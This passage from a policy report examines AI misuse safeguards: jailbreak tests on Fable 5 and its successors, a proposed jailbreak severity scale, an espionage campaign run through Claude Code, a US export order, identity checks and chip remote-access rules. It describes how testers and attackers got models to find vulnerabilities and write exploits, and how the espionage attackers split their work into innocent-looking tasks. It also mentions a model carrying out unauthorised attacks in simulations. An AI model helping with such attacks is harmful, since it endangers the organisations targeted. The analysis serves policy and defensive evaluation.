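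AISI's result is more informative because a government body tested the final launch version and Anthropic quoted its findings. AISI needed only a few hours to get answers to single questions about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. It could not reliably get the model to complete a long attack in the time available, but was working on changes that might make this possible. AISI warned against treating the number of hours as a measure of the safeguards' strength, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test.

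The unnamed partner's 30 known jailbreaks all failed on harmful cybersecurity questions, but AISI's specialists soon found a new one that worked. Someone who copies a technique from a web forum will therefore probably fail, while a skilled team may make progress within days. This difference matters for a mandate because many more people can copy a jailbreak than invent one.

### The June jailbreaks and the new classifier

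Shortly after Fable 5 launched, a hacker announced a jailbreak of the model, but Anthropic denied that it was a real one, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*. 0DIN, a firm that runs a bug bounty for AI systems, reported that 11 jailbreaks it already knew about worked on the first day. It regards 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before testing was complete. 0DIN counted 91 jailbreaks for Opus 4.8 and 130 for Opus 4.7, according to Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*.

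0DIN has a commercial interest in showing that jailbreaks are common, and a count of jailbreaks does not show how much harm each could do. Its result may not contradict the unnamed partner's, because the partner's covered only cybersecurity questions. But both 0DIN's figures and Anthropic's suggest that each new model was harder to jailbreak than the last.

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) tested Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 on 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The researchers generated hundreds of thousands of attacks with software from the Italian research institute AI4I, and a panel of three AI models voted on whether each apparent success was real. Both models resisted most attacks. Attacks that disguised a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successes came from attackers that adapted after each failure. A safeguard test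 that uses only a fixed list of known jailbreaks will therefore make a model look safer than it is.

Researchers at Amazon found the jailbreak that led to the June order. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's figure of over 99% for its new classifier applies only to this technique. The company does not say how many attempts it made or how much it varied the wording, and no outside tester has been named as the source of the figure.

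Even if the figure is exact, it applies to a single attempt. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have about a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are seldom independent, and a vendor can suspend an account that triggers repeated blocks, so the risk may be much lower. Anthropic adds that the few answers that get through may lack the detail an attacker would need.

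Anthropic gives no number for the extra coding requests that the classifier wrongly blocks. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that after the model returned in July, some users complained of blocked questions about basic biology and tighter limits on coding. The reported praise for the safeguards from CAISI, the US government's testers, also comes without figures. It covered the old safeguards as well as the new ones, so the testers apparently considered Fable 5 well protected even before the change that brought it back.

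### Later models and later tests

In July 2026, Anthropic gave Opus 5 the same safeguards as Fable 5, except that Opus 5 can look for vulnerabilities in source code. Fable 5.1, released in September, has the same exception but still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, which attackers more often work with because they lack the source code. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reports significantly fewer blocks on defensive coding than with Fable 5, though more than with Opus 5. Anthropic again made these comparisons itself.

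Three outside companies attacked Fable 5.1 before release:

- Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone.
- 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and obtained nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon.
- Gray Swan's automated attacker got useful information on 2 of 200 harmful or borderline questions. It also got the model to find known flaws in code, which the rules now allow, but no working exploits.

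Trajectory Labs reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and classified one as permitted work. In the other ten, the testers got pieces of help that the policy allowed, without showing Fable 5.1 the target or the purpose. Six of the ten produced no exploit, and the other four produced one only with the help of a second, weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well by themselves, but reports no test of this.

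There is little independent evidence from the second half of 2026. None of the red-team publications AISI lists up to 23 November follows up on Fable 5's misuse safeguards or reports a similar test of its successors. A September publication on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra concerns attacks that the model carried out in simulations without authorisation, not users getting past safeguards.

No one appears to have publicly confirmed a universal jailbreak of Fable 5, Fable 5.1 or Opus 5. In September, Anthropic said it had no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak of any of the three. That doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak, which could fall short of critical if it were hard to find or use. AISI's early progress on Fable 5 is a good reason to treat the question as open.

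### Scoring how bad a jailbreak is

The dispute over Amazon's report was partly about severity, and governments and companies had no common scale for measuring it. Anthropic proposed one in June and published a draft in July. Its Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0, for findings of no practical concern, to CJS-4, for critical ones. Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

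Suppose a researcher finds a way to make a model write working exploits for one type of flaw in a popular database program. No other public tool can do this. Each exploit takes two days of skilled prompting, and the researcher tells only the vendor. The draft would assess the case on four points:

| Criterion | Question | Hypothetical case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does it take attackers beyond the tools they have? | High, perhaps the maximum of 4, since it does an expert's work that no other tool can do |
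| Breadth | On how many targets and tasks does it work? | Low to middling, since it works on many flaws of one type |
| Ease of weaponisation | How much effort does an attack take once someone knows the technique? | Low, because of the two days of prompting |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker learn the technique? | Zero, because a trusted person has kept it confidential |

The vendor adds the four scores to get a provisional level, which here would probably be in the lower or middle part of the scale. Officials or engineers who think the danger is greater can argue for a higher level, but nobody can lower the result. If someone then posted the technique online, the discoverability score would rise to its maximum and the level might rise too, even though the model had not changed.

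A jailbreak with a capability gain of zero is rated CJS-0 without further scoring. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let users find the flaw before then would have been severe, but one that lets them find it today gives attackers nothing new. If weaker models could do the same work, as Anthropic says, Amazon's finding would presumably have scored zero as well.

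One weakness of adding the scores is that a dangerous jailbreak can get a lower total because it is secret. A foreign intelligence service might spend months developing a jailbreak and tell nobody. The jailbreak would score low on discoverability, even though the people a government most feared already had it. The power to raise a level helps only if the vendor learns that the jailbreak exists.

Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the scale resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. Anthropic is drafting the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. By September, Anthropic was using the four criteria in its system card, where it still referred to "our" framework. There is no sign yet that governments have adopted the framework.

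0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* offers an alternative to Anthropic's scale. It scores jailbreaks from 0 to 10, and 40% of the score depends on how many vendors and models a technique affects. A very harmful jailbreak that worked only on Fable 5 would score poorly on that part, while Anthropic's scale would not penalise it for affecting only one model. A law that referred to "severe" jailbreaks would therefore have to define severity.

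### Monitoring after access: the November 2025 espionage campaign

A classifier assesses a conversation as it happens, while monitoring looks for patterns across many conversations and sometimes many accounts. The best-known case is a campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and described that November in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*.

Anthropic attributed the campaign with high confidence to a group backed by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, the company's programming tool, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per target.

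The attackers pretended to work for a legitimate security company and presented the operation to Claude as a series of ordinary technical tasks, each of which could look innocent by itself. The volume was harder to explain, since Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Over ten days, Anthropic worked out the extent of the operation, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified victims and the authorities.

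Monitoring ended a campaign that the model's refusals had failed to prevent. It also alerted victims to intrusions they might not have noticed and gave Anthropic examples for training better classifiers.

But some of the break-ins had already succeeded, and AI leaves less time for monitoring to stop an attack. At two requests per second, an attacker can make 172,800 requests in a day, so a team that reviews suspicious accounts every morning may not see an attack until it is over. The banned group could also switch to another company's model, and Anthropic can't say how many similar campaigns it missed.

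The account of the campaign also comes almost entirely from Anthropic. Some security researchers criticised the company for not publishing technical evidence, such as the attackers' internet addresses, that would let others check its claims or search their own networks for signs of the attack. Anthropic's report does include details that make the attack look less impressive. For example, Claude sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work, so the attackers had to check its results.

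Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for Fable 5 is partly a response to attacks spread over many requests. It applies even when a business reaches the model through another company's cloud. An attacker can still work slowly enough that the early requests are deleted before the later ones look suspicious, or divide the work between vendors. In the four Trajectory Labs tests that ended in an exploit, Fable 5.1's vendor would have seen only part of the work if the second model had belonged to a competitor. Vendors could detect more by sharing information about suspicious customers, but this would further reduce privacy.

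### What a law could realistically require

A news report quoted by Willison said that one option under discussion after the June order was to make Anthropic's models impossible to jailbreak, but warned that this might not be achievable. Test results support the warning. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, a member of AISI, says the institute's researchers broke the safeguards of every frontier model they tested. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated method that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. Trajectory Labs spent about five days trying this method on Anthropic's new safeguards and found no universal jailbreak, though it made some progress.

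A vendor cannot prove that no jailbreak exists, because people can word a request in practically unlimited ways and testers can try only some of them. Even a very small failure rate lets more misuse through as the number of attempts grows. To stop every attack, the vendor would have to block every request that might contribute to one, including many ordinary programming requests.

The scope of a ban on jailbreaks would also depend on which uses each vendor prohibits. A request to find vulnerabilities in source code could count as a jailbreak of Fable 5 but as normal use of Fable 5.1. A vendor could therefore reduce the number of jailbreaks by permitting more uses, without making anyone safer.

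The law could instead specify how much effort the safeguards must withstand. For certain kinds of malicious request, AISI found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. A 40-fold increase turns 15 minutes of work into ten hours. The extra work will not stop an intelligence service, but it may discourage a petty criminal and gives the vendor more time to notice the attack. Anthropic says it expects Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is already close to a performance standard.

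A statute might require that ten specialists with API access and automated tools fail to find a universal jailbreak for a published list of dangerous tasks within 20 working days. They would have to attack the version that customers use, not a similar model, and they would need inside information. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that showing government testers its classifiers' scores helped them find weaknesses faster. Without such help, a test might mostly measure how long outsiders take to understand the system.

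The standard would also need a limit on wrongful blocks, since a vendor could pass any jailbreak test by refusing every request to do with computers. An outside tester could run a sample of real defensive work through the classifier and publish the share it blocked. For jailbreaks found after release, the law could set deadlines by severity, from immediate action on a critical one to no action on one that gives attackers nothing new. It should also require a new test whenever the vendor substantially changes the classifier, because the vendor could otherwise pass with a strict threshold and loosen it when customers complained.

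## Whether vendors can verify who their users are

A vendor that asks for enough documents can usually confirm that a real person or a registered company opened an account. Confirming that person's nationality is harder, and the vendor can seldom be sure who is using the account a month later. Checks therefore work best on a small number of organisations that want a dangerous tool and expect to be vetted. They work badly when a government wants a vendor to sort millions of existing customers overnight, as the US government did in June 2026.

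### The June 2026 order

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. The same day it gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of partners. *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (The Straits Times, 2026) cites a person close to the company who said the government had tested Fable 5 beforehand and approved its release.

By Friday the administration had changed its mind. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had passed on a researcher's finding that a jailbreak of Fable 5 might help people carry out cyberattacks. In Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an official also attributes the decision to another company's claim, but says the claim was about a jailbreak of Mythos. The two products share an underlying model, which may explain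 the confusion.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June. From then on, the company needed a licence to provide either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere, including its own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for violations. According to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026), Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

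Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers on the night of the US order because it could not distinguish Americans from other users in real time. The order did not require Anthropic to shut out Americans, according to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026).

In his letter, Lutnick justified the order by citing the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. He did not explain why that risk called for these restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Two days later, a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about the release (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

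A ban on foreigners addresses the worry about foreign intelligence services better than it addresses the other two complaints. It would not fix a jailbreak that any American could use or make Anthropic more careful. Still, officials who have just heard about a flaw and cannot yet judge its severity have some reason to stop access before investigating, since a hostile agency could be using the model in the meantime.

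Anthropic thought the flaw was minor. It described the technique as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found a few simple, known vulnerabilities. When Anthropic later tried the same tasks on other models, Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all found the same vulnerabilities. Even Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, reproduced the single demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but others could repeat most of them because the models were publicly available.

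The company's technical staff then talked to officials almost every day and met them at the Commerce Department on 15 June. On 26 June, Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a named list of "trusted partners" in the United States. Tech Policy Press reports that the partners' foreign employees, and Anthropic's own, could use it without a licence. Anthropic could not tell what citizenship each user held, but it could tell which organisation they worked for, and access now depended on that instead.

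Lutnick withdrew all the controls on 30 June, citing BIS's evaluation of "the diversion risks now presented" by the two models, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fable 5 was available again the next day.

By then Anthropic had trained its new classifier, which improved the request lock. It had also promised the government earlier access to future models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, and prompt warnings about significant jailbreaks. Its published commitments did not include checking users' nationality, and the dispute ended with the verification problem that had caused the shutdown still unsolved.

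In July, BIS head Jeffrey Kessler told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the order and had not needed to, according to S&P Global (2026). Legion, a legal technology company, sued the government because its Canadian teams lost access. They were among the people the order was written to exclude, although nobody had suggested that they worked for a foreign military.

### What Anthropic may now collect

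According to an older version of Anthropic's *Privacy Policy*, the company collected each user's name, email address and phone number at sign-up, along with payment details from paying customers. Its servers also recorded each device's network address, but none of this information establishes citizenship.

Under a policy that took effect on 8 July 2026, Anthropic may ask some users to verify their age or identity. Depending on the method, it may collect birth dates, ID numbers, photographs or videos, images of identity documents, and facial geometry templates (measurements that let software compare one picture of a face with another), according to CyberInsider's *Anthropic to introduce age and ID checks for Claude users*.

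HSF Kramer says Anthropic's updated policy also covers citizenship and nationality, and presumes the company was trying to comply with the June order. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* (2026) reports that Anthropic published the policy on 8 June, four days before the order, which is evidence against this explanation for the policy as a whole. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* also reports that an Anthropic engineer said the identity checks affected only a small subset of users and had nothing to do with Fable or Mythos.

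The changes apply only to consumer accounts (the Free, Pro and Max plans). Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) excludes its Team and Enterprise plans and its developer platform, which provides API access. Anthropic has separate checks for some of those customers, such as the Cyber Verification Program, but most business users never show it an identity document. If Commerce repeated the order, Anthropic would probably have to shut everyone out again, or at least all its business customers until they had vouched for their staff.

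Collecting documents also creates new risks. The Next Web's *Anthropic's new privacy policy collects biometric data from flagged Claude users* reports that about 2,500 files belonging to Persona, the firm that runs Anthropic's checks, were accessible to outsiders. Nobody has fully described what was in them. An Illinois law sets penalties of $1,000 to $5,000 per violation for companies that collect facial geometry without proper consent, and Facebook settled a case under that law for $650 million in 2021. If a vendor mishandled consent for 100,000 people in Illinois, the minimum penalty at one violation each would be $100 million. A vendor facing that liability will want to check as few faces as the law allows.

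### What each check establishes

Companies usually combine several checks, because each one answers a different question:

| Check | What it establishes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Somebody with a working card agreed to pay | Criminals use stolen or prepaid cards; a card's country is not its holder's nationality |
| Phone number | The user received a message at that number once | Online services rent out numbers in bulk |
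| Network address | Roughly where the connection comes from | A proxy or virtual private network makes the user appear to be elsewhere |
| Identity document | A plausible document exists with this name and birth date | The document may be forged, stolen or borrowed, and may not state citizenship |
| Face match | The person at the camera resembles the photo on the document | An accomplice can pass it honestly; a fake video may fool it |
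| Employer's attestation | An organisation vouches for the user | The organisation may be a front, or careless about who shares a login |

Location, identity and nationality are easy to confuse. A network address in Ohio could belong to an American's home computer that a criminal in another country has taken over. A driving licence is better evidence of identity, but Gizmodo points out that most states' licences do not record citizenship.

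Even a passport does not always show whether a user counts as a foreigner under US export rules, because those rules do not treat permanent residents as foreigners. A vendor that checked only passports would refuse an Indian engineer with a green card, whom it could lawfully serve. To avoid this mistake, the vendor would have to examine immigration papers, which few software companies know how to do.

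A vendor could leave verification to employers, who have already checked that their staff may work in the country. But employers can break the law by asking for too much proof. In 2023, General Motors agreed to pay $365,000 to settle a Justice Department claim that its export-control checks had discriminated against non-citizens by demanding unnecessary documents from permanent residents. Employers would also have to check staff who use the model indirectly through internal tools, which Greenberg Traurig identifies as a core technical challenge.

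Every check in the table can also work as intended and still let the wrong person in. A student in Texas could open an account with her own card, passport and face, then rent the login to a stranger for $30 a month. Resale services do this with many accounts at once, and their customers may never deal with the vendor. To the vendor, a family or small office sharing one login to save money looks much the same.

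To catch resale, the vendor has to watch how people use the account. Logins from Dallas and Hanoi within ten minutes are suspicious, and so is use around the clock. The vendor can also repeat the face match from time to time, but this would annoy honest customers and be of little use for API traffic, since a program can send requests when no person is present.

### Fraudulent accounts used to copy models

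In February 2026, Anthropic reported that three Chinese AI companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to distill Claude, which means copying the model through its answers. This is the largest published count of fraudulent accounts. Anthropic said the accounts had exchanged more than 16 million messages with Claude, and it attributed over 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic did not sell Claude in China, so the companies needed accounts that appeared to belong to someone else.

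The accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each. A programmer who sent 30 requests a day would reach that number in just over three weeks, so many of the accounts could have looked normal individually. Anthropic found signs of coordination across accounts, such as shared payment methods and traffic that rose and fell together. One proxy network ran more than 20,000 accounts at the same time and mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. When Anthropic closed one of the network's accounts, another replaced it.

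Other developers reported similar attempts that month but did not say how many accounts were involved. Google described a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts intended to draw out the reasoning of its Gemini models. OpenAI told a congressional committee that people linked to DeepSeek had reached its models through third-party services that hid where the requests came from.

Anthropic's figures deserve some caution. The company has long argued for tighter controls on China, and outsiders cannot check how it attributed the accounts. Its count also leaves out any accounts it missed, so the true number could be higher.

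Identity checks would slow a well-funded copier and might stop a smaller one. If each account in these campaigns had needed a different person's passport and face, and people had charged $50 to lend theirs (the price is a guess), 24,000 accounts would have cost $1.2 million. A company training a frontier model could afford that. But recruiting 24,000 people takes much longer than inventing 24,000 email addresses, and any recruit might tell the vendor.

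Anthropic responded partly by tightening verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes that fraudsters had exploited most often. Vendors set up these routes to make access cheaper or easier for people who lack a large company's paperwork, so honest students and small firms now face more checks too.

### Why a good check refuses mostly innocent people

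Suppose a vendor has 10 million accounts, of which 100 belong to people who intend serious harm. It introduces a check that catches 80 of the 100 and wrongly refuses 1% of everyone else. These figures are invented, and the check is probably better than any real one.

The vendor has 9,999,900 legitimate accounts, and 1% of them is 99,999. It therefore refuses 100,079 accounts in total, and the share of refusals that are correct is:

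80 ÷ (80 + 99,999) ≈ 0.0008, or about 1 in 1,250

The ratio is poor because malicious users are so rare, even though the check makes few mistakes. For half of the refusals to be correct, the check could wrongly refuse only 80 legitimate accounts, or about one in 125,000. No document check is nearly that accurate, if only because passports expire and cameras break.

A restricted programme gives a very different result. Suppose 1,000 people apply to use a model that can write working exploits. Most customers have no reason to apply, but criminals do, so let 100 of the applicants be malicious. The vendor uses exactly the same check:

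| | All customers | Restricted programme |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts or applicants | 10,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Malicious | 100 | 100 |
| Malicious and refused | 80 | 80 |
| Legitimate but refused | 99,999 | 9 |
| Refusals that are correct | About 1 in 1,250 | About 9 in 10 |
| Malicious but admitted | 20 | 20 |

In the restricted programme, the vendor can also correct its mistakes. If a reviewer needs 20 minutes to reconsider each refusal, 89 refusals take about 30 hours. The 100,079 refusals in the first case would take over 33,000 hours, or about a year's work for 17 people, so a vendor would automate those appeals or ignore them.

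But the restricted programme also admits 20 malicious people, and it gives them a more dangerous tool. About one in 46 of its approved users is malicious, compared with about one in 495,000 among accounts in general, so the vendor still has to monitor approved users.

The wider check may be worthwhile despite its poor ratio. If each wrongful refusal costs a customer $50, the 99,999 refusals cost about $5 million. The check would be worth it if it prevented more than $62,500 of harm for each malicious user it caught, and a single attack on a hospital can cost far more. But the calculation should count only the harm that refusals prevent, because a refused attacker can often try again with another identity or use a different company's model. Meanwhile, the honest customers who were refused remain without access.

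A ban by nationality would block more harmless users for each malicious one, even if the vendor made no errors. Suppose 6 million of the 10 million accounts belong to foreigners, including 80 of the 100 malicious ones. The ban would turn away 75,000 foreigners for every malicious user it blocked, and the 20 malicious Americans would keep their access.

### Vetted-access programmes

Anthropic and OpenAI restrict their most sensitive cybersecurity tools to approved users, so ordinary customers avoid most of the paperwork. A vendor can choose these users itself or accept applications.

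In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public and gave it to the first members it had chosen for Project Glasswing, a few dozen cybersecurity vendors and large technology companies, as well as the US government, according to HSF Kramer. The partners include Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Anthropic has little need to check documents for companies it already knows. Partners may use the model only for defensive cybersecurity, so access is restricted by purpose as much as by identity.

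This way of choosing members favours organisations that are already well known. After the June order, members also needed the government's approval. Commerce cleared some US organisations first, and at the end of the month Anthropic was still working with officials to restore access for its other partners, including those abroad. A foreign bank that needed Mythos 5 to find flaws in its own systems could therefore have to wait even if its security was excellent.

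Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program takes applications. OpenAI introduced a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Individuals could verify their identity on a website, and companies could request access for a whole team. Approved customers' software must request Daybreak's looser safeguards, so a company can use them for its security team and keep the ordinary safeguards for other staff.

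Approving an organisation does not determine who ends up using the model. In April, outsiders reached Mythos Preview because a contractor's access could pass to them. A stricter check on the contractor's identity would not have helped, since Anthropic already knew who the contractor was.

The risk grows with the number of logins. Suppose 40 approved organisations have 75 users each, and each of the 3,000 logins has a one-in-1,000 chance of being stolen or shared in a year. The chance that this happens to at least one of them is 1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 95%. (These figures are also invented, and the calculation assumes that each login is stolen or shared independently of the others.) Anthropic's requirement for company-controlled devices and phishing-resistant logins makes sense because it lowers the chance for each login, which another passport scan would not do.

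The government may also want to help decide who gets access. HSF Kramer cites reports from late June that the Trump administration asked OpenAI to stagger its release of GPT-5.6, starting with a smaller group of approved organisations. A vendor that agrees to such a request in effect lets officials help choose its list of customers, though no statute requires it to keep such a list.

### The November 2026 rule: knowing the customer's customer

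Export controls on chips rely on a longer chain of checks. In October 2023, BIS barred companies from exporting advanced chips to third countries for entities headquartered in China or Macau. Chinese companies could apparently still rent time on the same chips in data centres elsewhere, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how these rentals grew.

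BIS released an interim rule against remote access to GPUs on 15 November 2026. BIS (2026) credits the text to the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although the rule is BIS's own. The rule took effect on 19 November and deleted the old export-control entry for model weights, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

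Under the rule, a supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from restricted countries. Total processing performance, or TPP, measures a chip's computing power as roughly the trillions of operations it performs per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 performs about 1,980 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800 and the threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (The Vanguard USA, 2026) cites TechCrunch's figure of about 750.

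WilmerHale calls this threshold notably low, since the AI Diffusion Rule would have let companies export more than twice as much without a licence. The restricted countries are Macau and the 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. A company counts as restricted if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in one of them, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Dublin is restricted too.

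Suppose a supplier sells chips to a Norwegian data centre that rents 500 H100s to a Chinese games company and 300 to a Norwegian start-up. Whether the supplier needs a licence depends on who owns the start-up, which the supplier has never met. If the start-up is independent, the restricted total is 500 chips, or about 7.9 million TPP, and the supplier needs no licence. If it has a parent company in Shenzhen, the total is 800 chips, or about 12.6 million TPP, and the supplier needs one. This follows WilmerHale's reading, which counts all restricted companies together.

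BIS therefore expects the supplier to show that it did not know of a restricted use by obtaining and keeping records of the data centre's own KYC checks, including whether restricted persons own or control any of the customers, directly or indirectly. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that the supplier must tell the data centre that a later change to restricted use will also need BIS's permission. The total also covers linked data centres, so an operator cannot stay under the limit by splitting one customer's work between them.

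If the data centre will not or cannot answer, the supplier must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that if the supplier fails to do so, the law presumes that it knew about a restricted use, and it needs a licence. This presumption goes further than the existing definition of "knowledge", which already includes awareness of a high probability and so never let a supplier avoid the rule by ignoring warning signs.

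Suppose the Norwegian start-up really is independent but uses its rented chips to train a model for a company in Shanghai. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the rule also takes the direct customer's clients into account. The data centre would have to find out what the start-up does for them, but HSF Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle it to that information.

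Data centres that already serve restricted companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts data centres that provide computing power only for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products to online shoppers, if the exporter reports the arrangement. BIS also claims that renting chips to Chinese companies as far back as 2023 could have violated its rules. Morrison Foerster considers this claim contestable, but companies that relied on the earlier understanding of the rules now have to decide whether to report themselves.

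These checks are more likely to work than the nationality check in the June order. Few customers rent hundreds of advanced chips, so a supplier or data centre can examine each one. Companies leave records of ownership, although a determined buyer can hide behind nominees. The chips, unlike the questions people send to Fable 5, are also physical objects that inspectors can count. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that export controls can work only where such physical chokepoints exist, because enforcement relies on tracking inventories by serial number.

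The chip rule shifts a good deal of cost onto suppliers and data centres, including those with no restricted customers. Some of that shift should reduce the risk, because a supplier can refuse to ship to a data centre that won't answer its questions. Suppliers have less power over the clients of a data centre's customers, so the rule may add questionnaires about those clients without producing much information.

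### The 2024 proposal for US cloud companies

The Commerce Department had earlier proposed a broader check on people who rent American computers. Its January 2024 proposal would have covered infrastructure as a service, in which companies rent out servers and storage for customers to run their own software on. The idea came from an executive order that Trump signed in January 2021, on the last full day of his first term, after foreign hackers had used rented American servers to disguise their attacks.

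US cloud providers would have had to run a customer identification programme, recording each foreign customer's name, address, means and source of payment, email address, phone number and network addresses. They would also have had to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and certify their programmes to the government every year. President Biden's 2023 order on AI added a duty to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity.

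Cloud companies and their trade associations raised several objections:

- A provider cannot tell which customers are foreign without checking all of them, so Americans would have to prove who they were as well.
- Serious attackers would use stolen identities or American front companies.
- Legitimate foreign customers might move to providers outside the United States, where American investigators would see less.
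- Small providers and resellers would struggle to pay for checks that a company of Amazon's size could absorb.

Commerce had anticipated some of this and offered an exemption to providers that ran an approved programme for detecting and deterring abuse, which would have let them monitor behaviour instead of collecting documents. This seems a sensible alternative, since Anthropic caught the fraudulent Claude accounts through patterns of payment and traffic. But the exemption depended on Commerce's approval, and companies could not know in advance how strictly Commerce would judge them.

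The Commerce Department had not finished the rule when Trump returned to office in January 2025. He revoked Biden's AI order, which had been the basis for requiring companies to report AI training. The customer checks were based on Trump's own 2021 order and could have gone ahead, but Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule.

The 2024 proposal would have applied to a foreign student renting one small server, whereas the November 2026 rule concerns companies from restricted countries that use hundreds of advanced chips. The newer rule requires closer checks on far fewer customers, which works better when attackers are rare. But it governs chips that leave the United States, so it does not seem to apply when a Chinese company rents the same chips in Virginia, which the older proposal would have covered.

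## Whether locks matter when comparable models can be downloaded

A criminal whom one vendor turns away can try another model. The lock prevents harm only if the criminal then gives up, fails, or does less damage than the locked model would have allowed. Open-weight models are the most important substitutes, because nobody can cut off access to a model after it has been downloaded. The best of them trail the best closed models by roughly four to seven months, so a lock mainly delays misuse. The delay has lasting value only if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses attackers would have exploited.

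### The counterfactual test

To judge a lock, we have to compare what happens with it to what would have happened without it (the counterfactual test). Imagine that 100 people want to use a new model to break into hospitals, and the vendor's locks keep out 90 of them. If 60 of those 90 can do the same job with a model they download for free, the lock prevents 30 break-ins. The vendor still records 90 refusals, so counting refusals makes the lock look three times as effective as it is.

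The EU's Code of Practice and the AI Diffusion Rule contain a rough version of this test in their exceptions for models less capable than the best open-weight one. But a model can be weaker than the best open-weight model overall and still be better at one dangerous task, so regulators would do better to compare models task by task.

After the June 2026 order, Anthropic found that weaker models could reproduce what the jailbreak had got out of Fable 5. But those models would not all be equally useful to an attacker. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is only a partial substitute, because OpenAI has its own locks and could also be subject to a US order. Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 is a fuller substitute if attackers can run it on their own machines, as they can with K2.5 and K2.6, which are both listed as open-weight by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

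If Anthropic's results are right, shutting people out of Fable 5 did little to stop them from doing what the jailbreak allowed. The company had a strong interest in that conclusion, because the order had taken two of its products off the market. Its post also gives no success rates, so the weaker models may have needed many more attempts. The comparison involves only one technique, so it does not establish that Kimi K2.7 could replace Mythos 5, which the order also covered.

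### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into one score per model. One can estimate how far an open-weight model lags behind closed models by looking up when they reached about the same score. Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model released in April 2026, scored 152. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153 five months earlier. Single comparisons like this are uncertain, since the plausible range for Kimi K2.6's score runs from 148 to 159.

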